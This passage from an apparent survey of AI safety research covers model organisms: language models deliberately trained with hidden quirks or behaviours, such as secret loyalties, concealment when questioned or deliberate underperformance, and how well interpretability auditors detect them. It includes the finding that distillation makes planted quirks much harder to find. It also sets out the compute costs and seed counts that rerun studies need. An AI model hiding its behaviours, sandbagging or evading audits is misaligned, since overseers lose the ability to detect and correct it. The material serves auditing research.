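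The 32B replica has no second arm. Its checkpoints stand in for those that Ai2 did not publish, so any conclusion about how Olmo 3 acquired the habit depends on whether the replica followed the same path. Its makers could test this by training for another 900 steps and comparing the result with Ai2's checkpoint at step 1,000, both on the loss for a fixed set of examples and on how often the model mentions a test. The two won't match exactly, but a second rerun of the same 1,000 steps would show how large a mismatch to expect from chance.

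## Planting a behaviour during training or adding it afterwards

Most of the reruns so far start with a behaviour that a model already has and look for its cause. Researchers also train models to misbehave on purpose. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Model organisms are useful because researchers know exactly what is wrong with them.

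In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues used model organisms to test whether deceptive behaviour persists through safety training. Other researchers use them to test auditing tools, which look for hidden behaviours in a model. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the tool failed or there was nothing to find. With a model organism, researchers know which behaviour was planted, so they can check the auditor's answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that it doesn't admit to when asked.

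The usual way to make a model organism is to train a finished assistant a little more on examples of the behaviour. These may be conversations that show the behaviour or synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, that treat it as fact. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, point out that AI companies instead post-train on a broad mixture of tasks, so the loss covers most of what the model does. Narrow fine-tuning leaves nearly all of the model's behaviour out of the loss, and that behaviour can change in strange ways without penalty. If these changes make the planted behaviour easy to find, a detection tool could work on a model organism but fail on a model that picked up the same behaviour in ordinary training.

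### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such changes exist and are easy to read. They took 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and ran each one and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

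$$
\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}'_j(x_i)-\mathbf{a}_j(x_i)\right],
$$

where $N$ is 10,000, $\mathbf{a}'_j(x_i)$ is the fine-tuned model's activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$, and $\mathbf{a}_j(x_i)$ is the original model's.

They then translated these averages into words and added them to the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. With the average difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".

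To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the translated words and the altered answers to GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 30 of the 33 organisms (91%). It succeeded in 82% with the same information and no prompts, but in only 39% without the information, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favouring baking on every token, because no examples on other topics penalise this. To test this explanation, they replaced the component of the activations along $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j$ with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three small models they tried, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, so this bias had helped on the training data and mostly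 hurt elsewhere.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this sort. Minder and colleagues also compared some of the organisms with the base model instead of the finished assistant, so the difference included all of post-training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. GPT-5 did about as well as before. Fine-tuning on a single subject had masked the trace of the rest of post-training. This makes these organisms poor stand-ins for models that change during post-training.

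Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. But in one of the three models, mixing also weakened the model's belief in the planted false facts. Some of the reduction in the trace could therefore come from a weaker behaviour rather than from more natural training.

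### One quirk, seven training methods

That study had no model that had learned the same behaviour through ordinary post-training. Making one requires rerunning a stage of a fully open model's post-training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2 1B. It reran the DPO stage from the released SFT checkpoint after adding a harmless quirk to a small part of Ai2's 378,301 preference pairs. The paper calls this integrated DPO, and it approximates what would have happened if the original data had taught the quirk by chance.

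| Quirk | What the model does | Change to the preference data | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | Gives one of eight false tips, such as baking at 450°F or cooling the cake in the freezer | New pairs whose two responses differ only in the false tip | About 2.4% |
| Italian food | Favours Italian dishes when the user asks an open question about food | Rewritten preferred responses in existing pairs | About 1.2% |
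| Submarines | Mentions submarines when the subject is military | Pairs from other preference datasets, with the preferred response rewritten | 1.8% |

The researchers first tried swapping the labels on existing pairs, as Xiao and Aranguri did, but gave this up because it works only if the quirk already appears in some rejected responses. Swapping also reverses pairs meant to teach helpfulness or safety.

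The other six methods add the quirk after DPO, starting from the released DPO checkpoint. They use DPO on pairs that show the quirk, SFT on conversations that show it, or SFT on synthetic documents about it, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers repeated all seven methods on Google's Gemma 3 1B. Google hasn't published Gemma's preference data, so they ran OLMo's DPO stage on top of the finished Gemma model. The integrated Gemma models therefore imitate ordinary training less closely than the OLMo ones do. Including repeat runs of the cake models and a second set of submarine models trained on different data, there were 61 models in total.

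A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, which earlier benchmarks, including AuditBench, hadn't done. On 435 test questions, the OLMo versions gave false baking tips in 23% to 31% of their answers, favoured Italian food in 9% to 15%, and mentioned submarines in 75% to 81%. The quirks appeared in at most 1% of answers to 1,000 unrelated questions. The researchers also tested whether a language model could guess the quirk from ordinary answers. It often could for the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the researchers excluded those and the matching Gemma models.

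They used four interpretability methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model that can answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- Activation steering, which Minder and colleagues also used, exaggerates whatever the training changed by adding the average activation difference to the model's activations.
- The logit lens treats activations from an earlier layer as if they came from the last one, and lists the words they would make most likely.
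- The Jacobian lens works the same way but first corrects for how the network's representations change from layer to layer, which helps most in the early layers.

In the main results, all four methods work on the difference between the quirky model and an ancestor shared by all its versions, which for OLMo is the SFT checkpoint. For oracles and steering, a language model that hasn't been told the quirk guesses what it is, and a second one grades the guess. For the two lenses, a language model that has been told the quirk picks the relevant words from the top 100, and the score is their total probability. This makes the test easier for the lenses, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which words to look for.

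### How much the training method mattered

The submarine models give a clear picture of the spread. These are the OLMo versions, with their logit-lens scores at the last layer:

| Training method | Examples seen in training | Answers that mention submarines (%) | Logit-lens score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 385,283 | 80.5 | 3.4 |
| DPO afterwards, mixed with unrelated data | 640 | 77.5 | 9.5 |
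| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 368 | 74.9 | 20.8 |
| SFT on conversations, mixed | 3,040 | 76.6 | 16.2 |
| SFT on conversations, unmixed | 1,040 | 75.2 | 68.7 |

The integrated model mentions submarines at least as often as the others, yet its score is about a twentieth of the unmixed SFT model's. The logit lens would seem to work well if tested only on the last model in the table, but barely at all if tested only on the first.

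Integrated DPO had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering across all three quirks and both base models. Oracles led to the right quirk 10.8% of the time for integrated models, compared with 41.1% for all the trained models. If those averages weight each model equally, the models that got their quirk after DPO averaged about 47%. This supports Minder and colleagues' objection.

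The main exception is the logit lens on Italian food, where the integrated OLMo model scored highest of the seven. This is weak evidence against the general pattern, because the score comes from the middle layer, and according to the paper's appendix, logit-lens scores there were at or below the noise level for nearly every model.

The ranking of the other methods depended on the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents are easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, but this order did not hold throughout the matched comparison. Their result may partly reflect how strongly each of their models shows its behaviour, or it may hold only for their behaviours and tools.

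Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Minder and colleagues proposed, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it clearly lowered the score twice, clearly raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Matching the quirk's strength may explain the disagreement, because a model trained on a mixture often needs more examples to show the quirk as often as one trained on unmixed data. The mixed DPO version of the cake model saw 13,504 examples and the unmixed one 2,688. Any benefit from the dilution could disappear with the longer training. The studies also mixed in different data. Minder and colleagues used web text, while Szablewski and colleagues used web text with the synthetic documents and HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, in all other cases. They later found that about 36% of HelpSteer3 consists of duplicates, so their mixed data was less varied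 than they intended.

To measure the role of chance, the researchers trained all seven versions of the OLMo cake model with three different data orders. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the large differences between training methods aren't due to luck. But the cake quirk was a poor choice for this test, because it was hard to find by almost any method and scores near zero have little room to vary. The integrated Italian and submarine models were each trained with only one data order.

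The source of the quirk data mattered more than its order. The researchers built a second set of submarine models from fully synthetic pairs and trained them to mention submarines about as often as the first set. These models were generally harder to interpret than the ones built from existing datasets, and the training methods ranked differently. The researchers haven't identified which features of the data caused this.

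### Distillation from a model that already has the quirk

An integrated run used four H100 graphics cards for about four hours, while adding a quirk afterwards took about half an hour on one A100, an older card. The researchers therefore looked for a method that needed less compute but produced models as hard to interpret as the integrated ones. They found that distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's responses, did this.

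First, a model with the quirk, the teacher, answers prompts on the quirk's subject, such as questions about food. The researchers keep all of the answers, including the many that don't show the quirk. They then train a clean model, the student, on those answers with SFT. Finally, they choose the point in training at which the student shows the quirk about as often as the teacher.

Each student had a different base model from its teacher's, so OLMo models taught Gemma models and vice versa. This avoids subliminal learning, in which a student with the same base model as its teacher picks up the teacher's traits even from seemingly unrelated data, as the cat-loving model did from numbers. There were eight teachers for each quirk and base model, and two versions of the training data for each teacher, making 96 students. The eighth teacher in each group was an ordinary model following a written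 instruction to show the quirk. The results cover 87 students, because one produced incoherent text and eight had learned from the submarine models already excluded.

| Model type | Oracle accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1 |
| All students of trained models | 16.3 |
| Students of SFT models, conversations | 28.9 |
| Students of SFT models, synthetic documents | 21.7 |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8 |
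| Students of models given the quirk by DPO afterwards | 6.0 |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8 |

The students were harder to read than the trained models for every quirk and both base models, and the choice of teacher made a large difference. The 6.0% result is the most useful for someone on a small budget, because it means a researcher can add a quirk to a finished model with a few hundred or a few thousand preference pairs, distil it into another model, and get a student at least as hard for an oracle to read as a model from the full DPO rerun. This also works for open-weight models whose preference data isn't public.

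The gap between 6.0% and 10.8% doesn't show that distilled models are harder to read than integrated ones. The integrated average covers only six models, one for each combination of quirk and base model, so one unusually readable model could account for most of the gap. The oracle also fails about nine times in ten on both kinds of model, and at that failure rate the test can't show which models are harder to read.

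Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a quirk added afterwards is easy to find partly because the text used to add it has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it picks up the quirk without the style. The student's quirk may also be harder to find because it is diluted. An Italian-food teacher shows its quirk in only about one answer in eight, so the student trains mostly on food answers without it, and the quirk no longer appears in every example.

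The students of the instructed teachers count against both explanations. Their training data also came from a model's own answers, and the quirk was about as rare in it, yet oracles read these students easily. However, the instructed teachers showed the quirk in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers, and in some of their students the quirk was easy to detect from answers alone. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, and nobody yet knows why students of DPO models are so hard to read.

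### What the rerun was worth

On this measure, distillation matched the rerun and was cheaper. Showing this required the rerun, because the distilled models' score of 6.0% means little without a more realistic model to compare it with. The integrated models provided that comparison for three quirks in two small models. Researchers who now use distillation instead of a rerun are assuming that the match holds for other behaviours and larger models.

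There are reasons to doubt this. The quirks are harmless, and two of them have an obvious vocabulary. Researchers can use the logit lens to look for submarine words, but deception and deliberate underperformance have no comparable vocabulary. Szablewski and colleagues also think that their 1-billion-parameter models are probably too small for such behaviours.

The integrated runs are only partly realistic. They change one stage of training, and the researchers expect a quirk from SFT or pretraining to leave a different, probably fainter, trace. A language model wrote the new cake pairs so that the two responses in each pair differ in a single false tip, whereas in ordinary preference data an unwanted behaviour is mixed up with differences in length, tone and helpfulness.

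A low score also doesn't show that a model organism is realistic, because training damage can make a model hard to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should check that the model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still produces written reasoning and activations like the original model's. All 11 earlier studies they reviewed reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

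They then retested 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models. Those trained on conversations mixed with chat data had lost some of their chat ability, and their written reasoning was easier to tell apart from the original's. The logit lens worked better on models that had stayed close to the original. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge and 0.61 with its score on a test of chat quality. In one pair of cake models that showed the quirk equally often, the damaged model repeated itself when asked an ordinary question, and the logit lens found fewer words related to the quirk in it than in the healthy one. Some organisms may therefore look like hard tests only because they are damaged.

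This probably doesn't explain why integrated DPO models are hard to read, because DPO models in the retest kept more of their knowledge and chat ability than SFT models did. It is less clear for the distilled students, because each went through SFT and the retest didn't include them. Szablewski and colleagues checked only whether the students' text was coherent, and nearly all of the students passed. Running the same knowledge and chat tests on the students would show whether they are hard to read because the quirk is well hidden or because the model is worse.

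The link between damage and readability also varies by behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions. Among the models with a race bias, the Jacobian lens found more words about the bias in those with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among the models with a gender bias, it found fewer in those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40). Both correlations are across many training recipes, and the researchers don't claim that preserving a model's abilities makes its biases easier or harder to find.

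They recommend DPO over SFT and advise against adding chat data by default. In all six of their comparisons, chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's. In one mixture, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% in the original model. These results seem to conflict with the advice to mix in unrelated data because their unmixed medical models had almost no readable trace for mixing to remove. A researcher can measure the trace first and add data only if there is one.

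Their other recommendation is to average the parameters of the organism with those of the original:

$$
W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{organism}}.
$$

Setting $q=1$ gives the organism, and $q=0$ gives the original model. For one model with an age bias, lowering $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias faded too much. Changing $q$ takes almost no compute because it needs no further training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies similar checks to a model that deliberately does badly at finding difficult vulnerabilities. It reports results for instruction following, science, maths and coding alongside the planted behaviour, and the model stays close to its original in those four areas.

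Even a healthy model organism with a well-hidden quirk has a behaviour that somebody designed. Researchers could also try the four interpretability methods on behaviours that nobody planted, such as OLMo 2 7B's readiness to answer harmful requests that come with a word limit, which arose during DPO. They wouldn't need to retrain anything, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints from before and after the behaviour appeared are already released. But they would have only one such behaviour to test, and they couldn't vary how strongly the model shows it or how it arose.

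## What reruns cost and how many a finding needs

Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 graphics cards. At $2 per GPU-hour (one card for one hour), that comes to $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of those days.

These figures cover the cost of the whole cluster for the whole period, including any idle cards. For most post-training runs, the team also gives the number of cards and the duration, which is enough to calculate each run's cost separately. The GPU-hours and dollar amounts below are calculated from those numbers, except for the $2.75 million.

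| Part of the work | H100s | Duration | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training and evaluation | 1,024 | 56 days | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |
| Post-training period | 1,024 | 9 days | 221,000 | $442,000 |
| SFT sweep, four learning rates at once | 4 × 256 | 36 hours | 36,900 | $74,000 |
| One DPO job | 64 | 18 hours | 1,150 | $2,300 |
| Reinforcement learning for the first release | 224 | 5 days | 26,900 | $54,000 |
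| Extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think | 224 | 21 days | 112,900 | $226,000 |

The DPO row covers a single job because the cost breakdown gives the number of cards per job and the time for a full learning-rate sweep, but not the number of jobs in the sweep. Four jobs, as in SFT, would cost about $9,200. The $2.75 million excludes the 21-day extension, which came after the 56 days.

The SFT sweep and the first reinforcement-learning period used about 64,000 of the 221,000 GPU-hours in the post-training period. DPO probably added only a few thousand. Much of the rest must have gone to evaluation, failed jobs and idle GPUs. After the SFT sweep, the team spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints, a third as long as the training itself. Cluster faults stretched DPO over several days and delayed the reinforcement-learning runs by at least one day. A budget that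 counts only successful training runs would therefore be far too low.

DPO is the cheapest stage to rerun. One DPO job costs an eighth as much as one SFT run, and the 21-day extension cost as much as 98 DPO jobs. This probably helps explain why most published reruns by safety researchers change the preference data and stop before reinforcement learning.

### Runs at 1 to 7 billion parameters

Most safety reruns use much smaller models. In their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with SFT and DPO, using a recipe based on OLMo 2's. Each model took about 30 hours on an H200, a newer card than the H100: roughly 17 for SFT and 13 for DPO. Szablewski and colleagues' integrated DPO runs on OLMo 2 1B took a similar amount of time, about 16 H100-hours.

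For the 7B Olmo 3 models, Ettinger and colleagues list the number of SFT tokens but not the GPU-hours, so the hours have to be estimated. The 32B model's SFT runs each covered 45.2 billion tokens in 9,216 GPU-hours, or about 1,360 tokens per second per GPU, which is 70% of the model's pretraining speed. The 7B model processed 7,700 tokens per second per GPU in pretraining. If its SFT also ran at 70% of pretraining speed, the 3.4 billion tokens for the Instruct version would take about 180 GPU-hours. The 45.4 billion for the Think version would take about 2,400, more than ten times as many, because its training data includes written reasoning.

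A DPO run at 7B should take about 100 GPU-hours, based on multiplying the two 1B figures by seven. The estimate is rough because the compute needed also depends on response length. Timing 50 training steps, as Chang and colleagues did to compare set-ups, would give a better one.

Published 7B runs can use far less compute than this. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports 5.5 GPU-hours for SFT and 6 for DPO at 7B, and about 20 minutes for DPO at 1.5B. Such short runs presumably process much less data than an Olmo stage. They can show whether a method works, but they don't reproduce a developer's training.

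Software can change the compute needed as much as model size does. Ettinger and colleagues' SFT ran eight times faster in OLMo-core than in open-instruct, Ai2's other training code. Chang and colleagues began with open-instruct's standard settings, which took 66 H200-hours per model, and the eight GPUs spent most of their time exchanging data. Storing a full copy of the parameters on every GPU made SFT about three times faster and cut the total to 30 H200-hours per model. Over the 156 models in their main experiment, this saved about 5,600 GPU-hours, more than the 4,970 the experiment used.

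Another setting was also faster than the original, but the researchers ruled it out because its training loss differed from that of the original runs by more than their check allowed. They later found that the loss had been higher on 44 of 48 steps. A change that should affect only speed can therefore alter the model. This matters little in a rerun if the control uses the same setting, but it makes comparisons with the developer's checkpoint less reliable.

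### Rental prices and LoRA

Most H100s rent for $2 to $7 an hour, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, which a GPU rental company updated in November. The page gives a market median of about $3.39 and a price of about $12 for the most expensive eight-card machines. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97 per card. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a lower median of $1.60 in November 2026, but that figure also covers older and cheaper cards.

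The $2 per GPU-hour in Olmo 3's accounting is therefore at the low end of current H100 prices. At $3.39, the same 56 days would cost $4.7 million. A 7B DPO run of 100 GPU-hours would cost $200 at $2 per GPU-hour, $339 at $3.39 and $597 at $5.97. Prices also change quickly enough to disrupt a grant budget. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices earlier in 2026.

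LoRA is the usual way to save money. In full fine-tuning, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes with a common optimiser: four for the parameter, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100. LoRA keeps each of the network's large tables of parameters, $W$, frozen and learns a small correction:

$$
W' = W + BA,
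$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the width of Olmo 3 7B, has 16.8 million entries. With $r=16$, $A$ and $B$ together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The frozen parameters fit in 14 gigabytes, so one card is enough. In DPO, the frozen model can also serve as the reference, which saves a second copy. LoRA saves less time than memory, because every token still has to pass through all of the frozen parameters.

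The drawback is that a LoRA rerun may fail to produce the behaviour because its correction is restricted, whereas the developer's own run changed every parameter freely. Rosser and Lee's weak copy of Olmo 3's SFT used both LoRA and only 1% of the data, so it doesn't show which change made the copy weak. LoRA also adds random starting values, which full fine-tuning from a released checkpoint doesn't have. $B$ normally starts at zero, so every run begins as an exact copy of the released model, but $A$ starts from random numbers that differ between seeds and affect how the correction develops.

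A reasonable compromise is to screen many changes to the data with LoRA, then repeat the few that matter with full fine-tuning. Running the unmodified control with both methods and comparing each result with the developer's next checkpoint would show how much less realistic the LoRA runs are.

### How much chance changes a run

The best evidence on repeated pretraining comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that made ten runs per size, which differed in initial parameters and data order. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs, but the models agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

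Two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, and the training loss spiked in both. If a fifth of runs at some size went wrong like this, an experiment with one control and one treated model would have a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, but the two outliers show how a single comparison can mislead.

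A post-training rerun avoids much of this variation because every run starts from the same checkpoint. Chang and colleagues measured what remains using 150 models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two post-training seeds per run. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model complied with jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. A single model typically fell 3.4 percentage points from the average for its dataset. If the pretraining run and the post-training seed contribute to that gap in the same proportions, the seed alone moves the compliance rate by about 2 points.

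This split also determines what a researcher has to repeat. Four post-training seeds from one checkpoint can support a claim about that checkpoint, but a claim about how a preference dataset affects models in general needs several base models. Each 1B pretraining run took Chang and colleagues about 745 H200-hours, 25 times as many as SFT and DPO together. They cite a 7B project whose pretraining runs each took about 15,000 hours on the older A100.

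Other studies find more variation, though they measure different things. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1B Llama model fine-tuned on a public instruction dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. A single run per dataset could have shown that, but not which of two similar datasets was worse.

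In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects the training data, because the model trains on its own sampled attempts. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five sequences of post-training stages with three seeds on three base models. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on later reinforcement learning varied with the base model and the measure.

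Testing each model on more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which gives a sampling error of about ±3.4 points, and found that differences between training runs were roughly twice as large. Together, these give a single run a total error of about ±7.6 points. Using ten times as many questions would reduce this only to ±6.9, while averaging two training runs on the original questions would reduce it to ±5.9.

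### Runs needed for a given effect

The number of runs depends on the ratio between the effect and the variation from run to run. If $\delta$ is the true difference between two conditions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation across runs of the same condition, each condition needs about

$$
n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2
$$

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula is too optimistic when $n$ is small, because the researcher also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. The table allows for this, assuming an ordinary two-sided t-test.

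| Runs per condition | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 standard deviations |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 1.0 |

Some effects are large enough to detect with two or three runs. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO improved a model's descriptions of its own activations by 0.089 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Xiao and Aranguri reduced harmful answers by removing 30,000 preference pairs. The reduction was about six times the spread among their random controls, so two runs per condition would probably have been enough to detect it. Their two best rankings differed by only about one standard deviation, and detecting that difference would take 17 runs per condition.

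*PRIOR* (2026) compares two versions of the SFT data for a 7B model that answers questions about images, measuring accuracy after reinforcement learning. Over three seeds, one version averaged 69.58% and the other 67.47%, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. The 2.1-point difference is about 2.7 times the pooled standard deviation. Three runs are slightly too few to detect an effect of that size reliably, although the better version won in all three.

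The same number of runs can be enough for one comparison and too few for another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* trained 1.5B models with five methods and three seeds each, then tested them on school maths. SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points, about seven times the spread between seeds. IPO and KTO, two relatives of DPO, were 1.1 points apart, and KTO's scores varied so much that confirming the difference would take more than 30 runs of each method. The paper's standard deviations are also too low for estimating how many runs are needed, because they divide by the number of runs instead of one fewer. Correcting this raises them by 22% for three runs. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.45 and 12.43, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 instead of the reported 2.01.

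Standard deviations from so few runs are unreliable. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be half the measured one or six times as large. A researcher with several conditions can get a better estimate by pooling the spread within each condition, if the treatments don't change how much the runs vary. The spread also has to be measured on the outcome being studied. Szablewski and colleagues' cake models gave nearly the same interpretability scores with three data orders, but that is weak evidence of how much a rate of harmful answers would vary.

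### A budget for one experiment at 7B

The cost of a rerun study is

$$
C = p\,K S\,(h_{\text{train}} + m\,h_{\text{eval}}) + J + X,
$$

where $p$ is the price of a GPU-hour, $K$ the number of conditions, $S$ the number of seeds, $h_{\text{train}}$ the GPU-hours for one training run, $m$ the number of checkpoints tested per run and $h_{\text{eval}}$ the GPU-hours to test one. $J$ is the fee for an outside model that judges the answers, and $X$ covers trial runs, failures and people's time.

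Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing suspect pairs from Olmo 3 7B Instruct's preference data lowers the model's rate of harmful answers by 5 points. They train on the original data, the data with the suspect pairs removed, and the data with the same number of random pairs removed. If the rate has a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds, the effect is 2.5 standard deviations, so each of the three conditions needs four runs. The 12 runs take 1,200 GPU-hours at 100 each.

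Evaluation adds little to the total. Chang and colleagues generated and judged about 125,000 answers from each 1B model in 1.9 H200-hours. If the larger model takes seven times as long, 12,000 answers would take about 1.3 hours per model, or 16 for all 12 models. At the rate Xiao and Aranguri paid for their judge, judging 12,000 answers would cost about $8, or $95 for all 12 models. Checks, test runs, failed jobs and other analyses took up about 9% of Chang and colleagues' computation, so the researcher should allow another 10%, which brings the total to about 1,340 GPU-hours.

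| Price of an H100-hour | Cost with 4 seeds, to detect 5 points | Cost with 17 seeds, to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2,800 | $11,800 |
| $3.39 | $4,600 | $19,700 |
| $5.97 | $8,100 | $34,300 |

With one seed per condition, the study would cost around $1,150 at the middle price, but its three numbers would not be enough to tell a 5-point effect from an unlucky run.

Assuming a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, one week of setting up the code and tracking down failures costs $4,000, close to the $4,600 for computation. That work is nearly the same for one seed as for four, so extra seeds are good value, with each additional DPO run costing about $340 at the middle price.

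Evaluation takes a lot of compute when there are many checkpoints or long answers. Chang and colleagues tested only the final model from each run, which added about 6% to the compute used to train it. Testing ten checkpoints per run would have added more than 60%. They also limited answers to 512 tokens, while Latif and colleagues allowed Olmo 3 Think up to 12,000. If every answer were that long, testing one 7B checkpoint on 12,000 answers would take about 30 GPU-hours instead of 1.3, and testing ten would take three times as much compute as the DPO run.

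Tracing the change through to the finished assistant takes much more compute still. Ettinger and colleagues used 64 GPUs for the reinforcement-learning stage of the 7B Instruct model, eight to update the model and 56 to generate its attempts. Each day of training at that scale takes 1,536 GPU-hours, more than all 12 DPO runs together, and each of the 12 models would need its own run. Running the stage on one control and one treated model first, then repeating it only if the result would change the conclusion, would take less compute.

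### The exploratory work that a rerun can skip

Developers spend most of their compute on runs that never become the released model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final training runs of the whole Olmo 3 family and 6.85 million for development, or 82% of the total. At $2 an hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and development about $13.7 million. The total excludes 4.9 million hours on older AMD cards used to generate synthetic training data.

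Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) also says that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort "in some cases", and that publishing this work lets other labs avoid repeating expensive experiments. The announcement promotes a $152 million programme for open AI research, so Ai2 has an interest in the argument. The percentage measures what the developer spent, and outsiders save only the part documented well enough for them to use.

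Starting a rerun from a released SFT checkpoint still saves a very large amount of compute, because it skips both pretraining and the search for a recipe that works. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, pretraining the 7B model on 5.93 trillion tokens takes about 214,000 GPU-hours, as much as roughly 2,000 DPO runs. Chang and colleagues' 9% for checks, failures and side analyses is a rough guide to how much exploration remains when the recipe already exists, although their categories differ from Ai2's.

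Changing the data can mean repeating some of the exploration. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO because more preference training improved the model only up to a point, which varied by task, and then made it worse. The best settings for the original pairs may not suit an altered set. Trying four learning rates in every condition would quadruple the training compute. Keeping the developer's settings takes less compute but shows only what that recipe would have produced from the altered data.

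A released project can also include a developer's experiments close to the one a safety researcher has in mind. While choosing the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues reran DPO with 11 different mixtures of prompts, removing one subject at a time or adding more of another. Removing the safety prompts lowered the model's average over nine benchmarks from 54.3 to 51.0, mostly because its score on a coding test fell from 68.5 to 51.0. The table gives one score per mixture, with no repeated runs to show how much of a 3.3-point drop is chance. The safety prompts may affect more than refusals, but none of the nine benchmarks measures safety, so finding the effect on harmful answers would still require testing those models or doing a new set of runs.

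## How far small open pipelines resemble frontier training

Most of the models in these studies have 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the safety questions are often about frontier models, the most capable commercial systems. How well a result from OLMo applies to GPT or Claude depends on how similar their training is and whether the behaviour needs abilities that small models lack.

### Olmo 3's ability

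Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is strong for its size. Ettinger and colleagues compare it with three open-weight reasoning models, also with about 32 billion parameters. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3 | Qwen3 VL Think | DeepSeek R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 56.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
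| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 23.8 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 61.8 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 26.2 |
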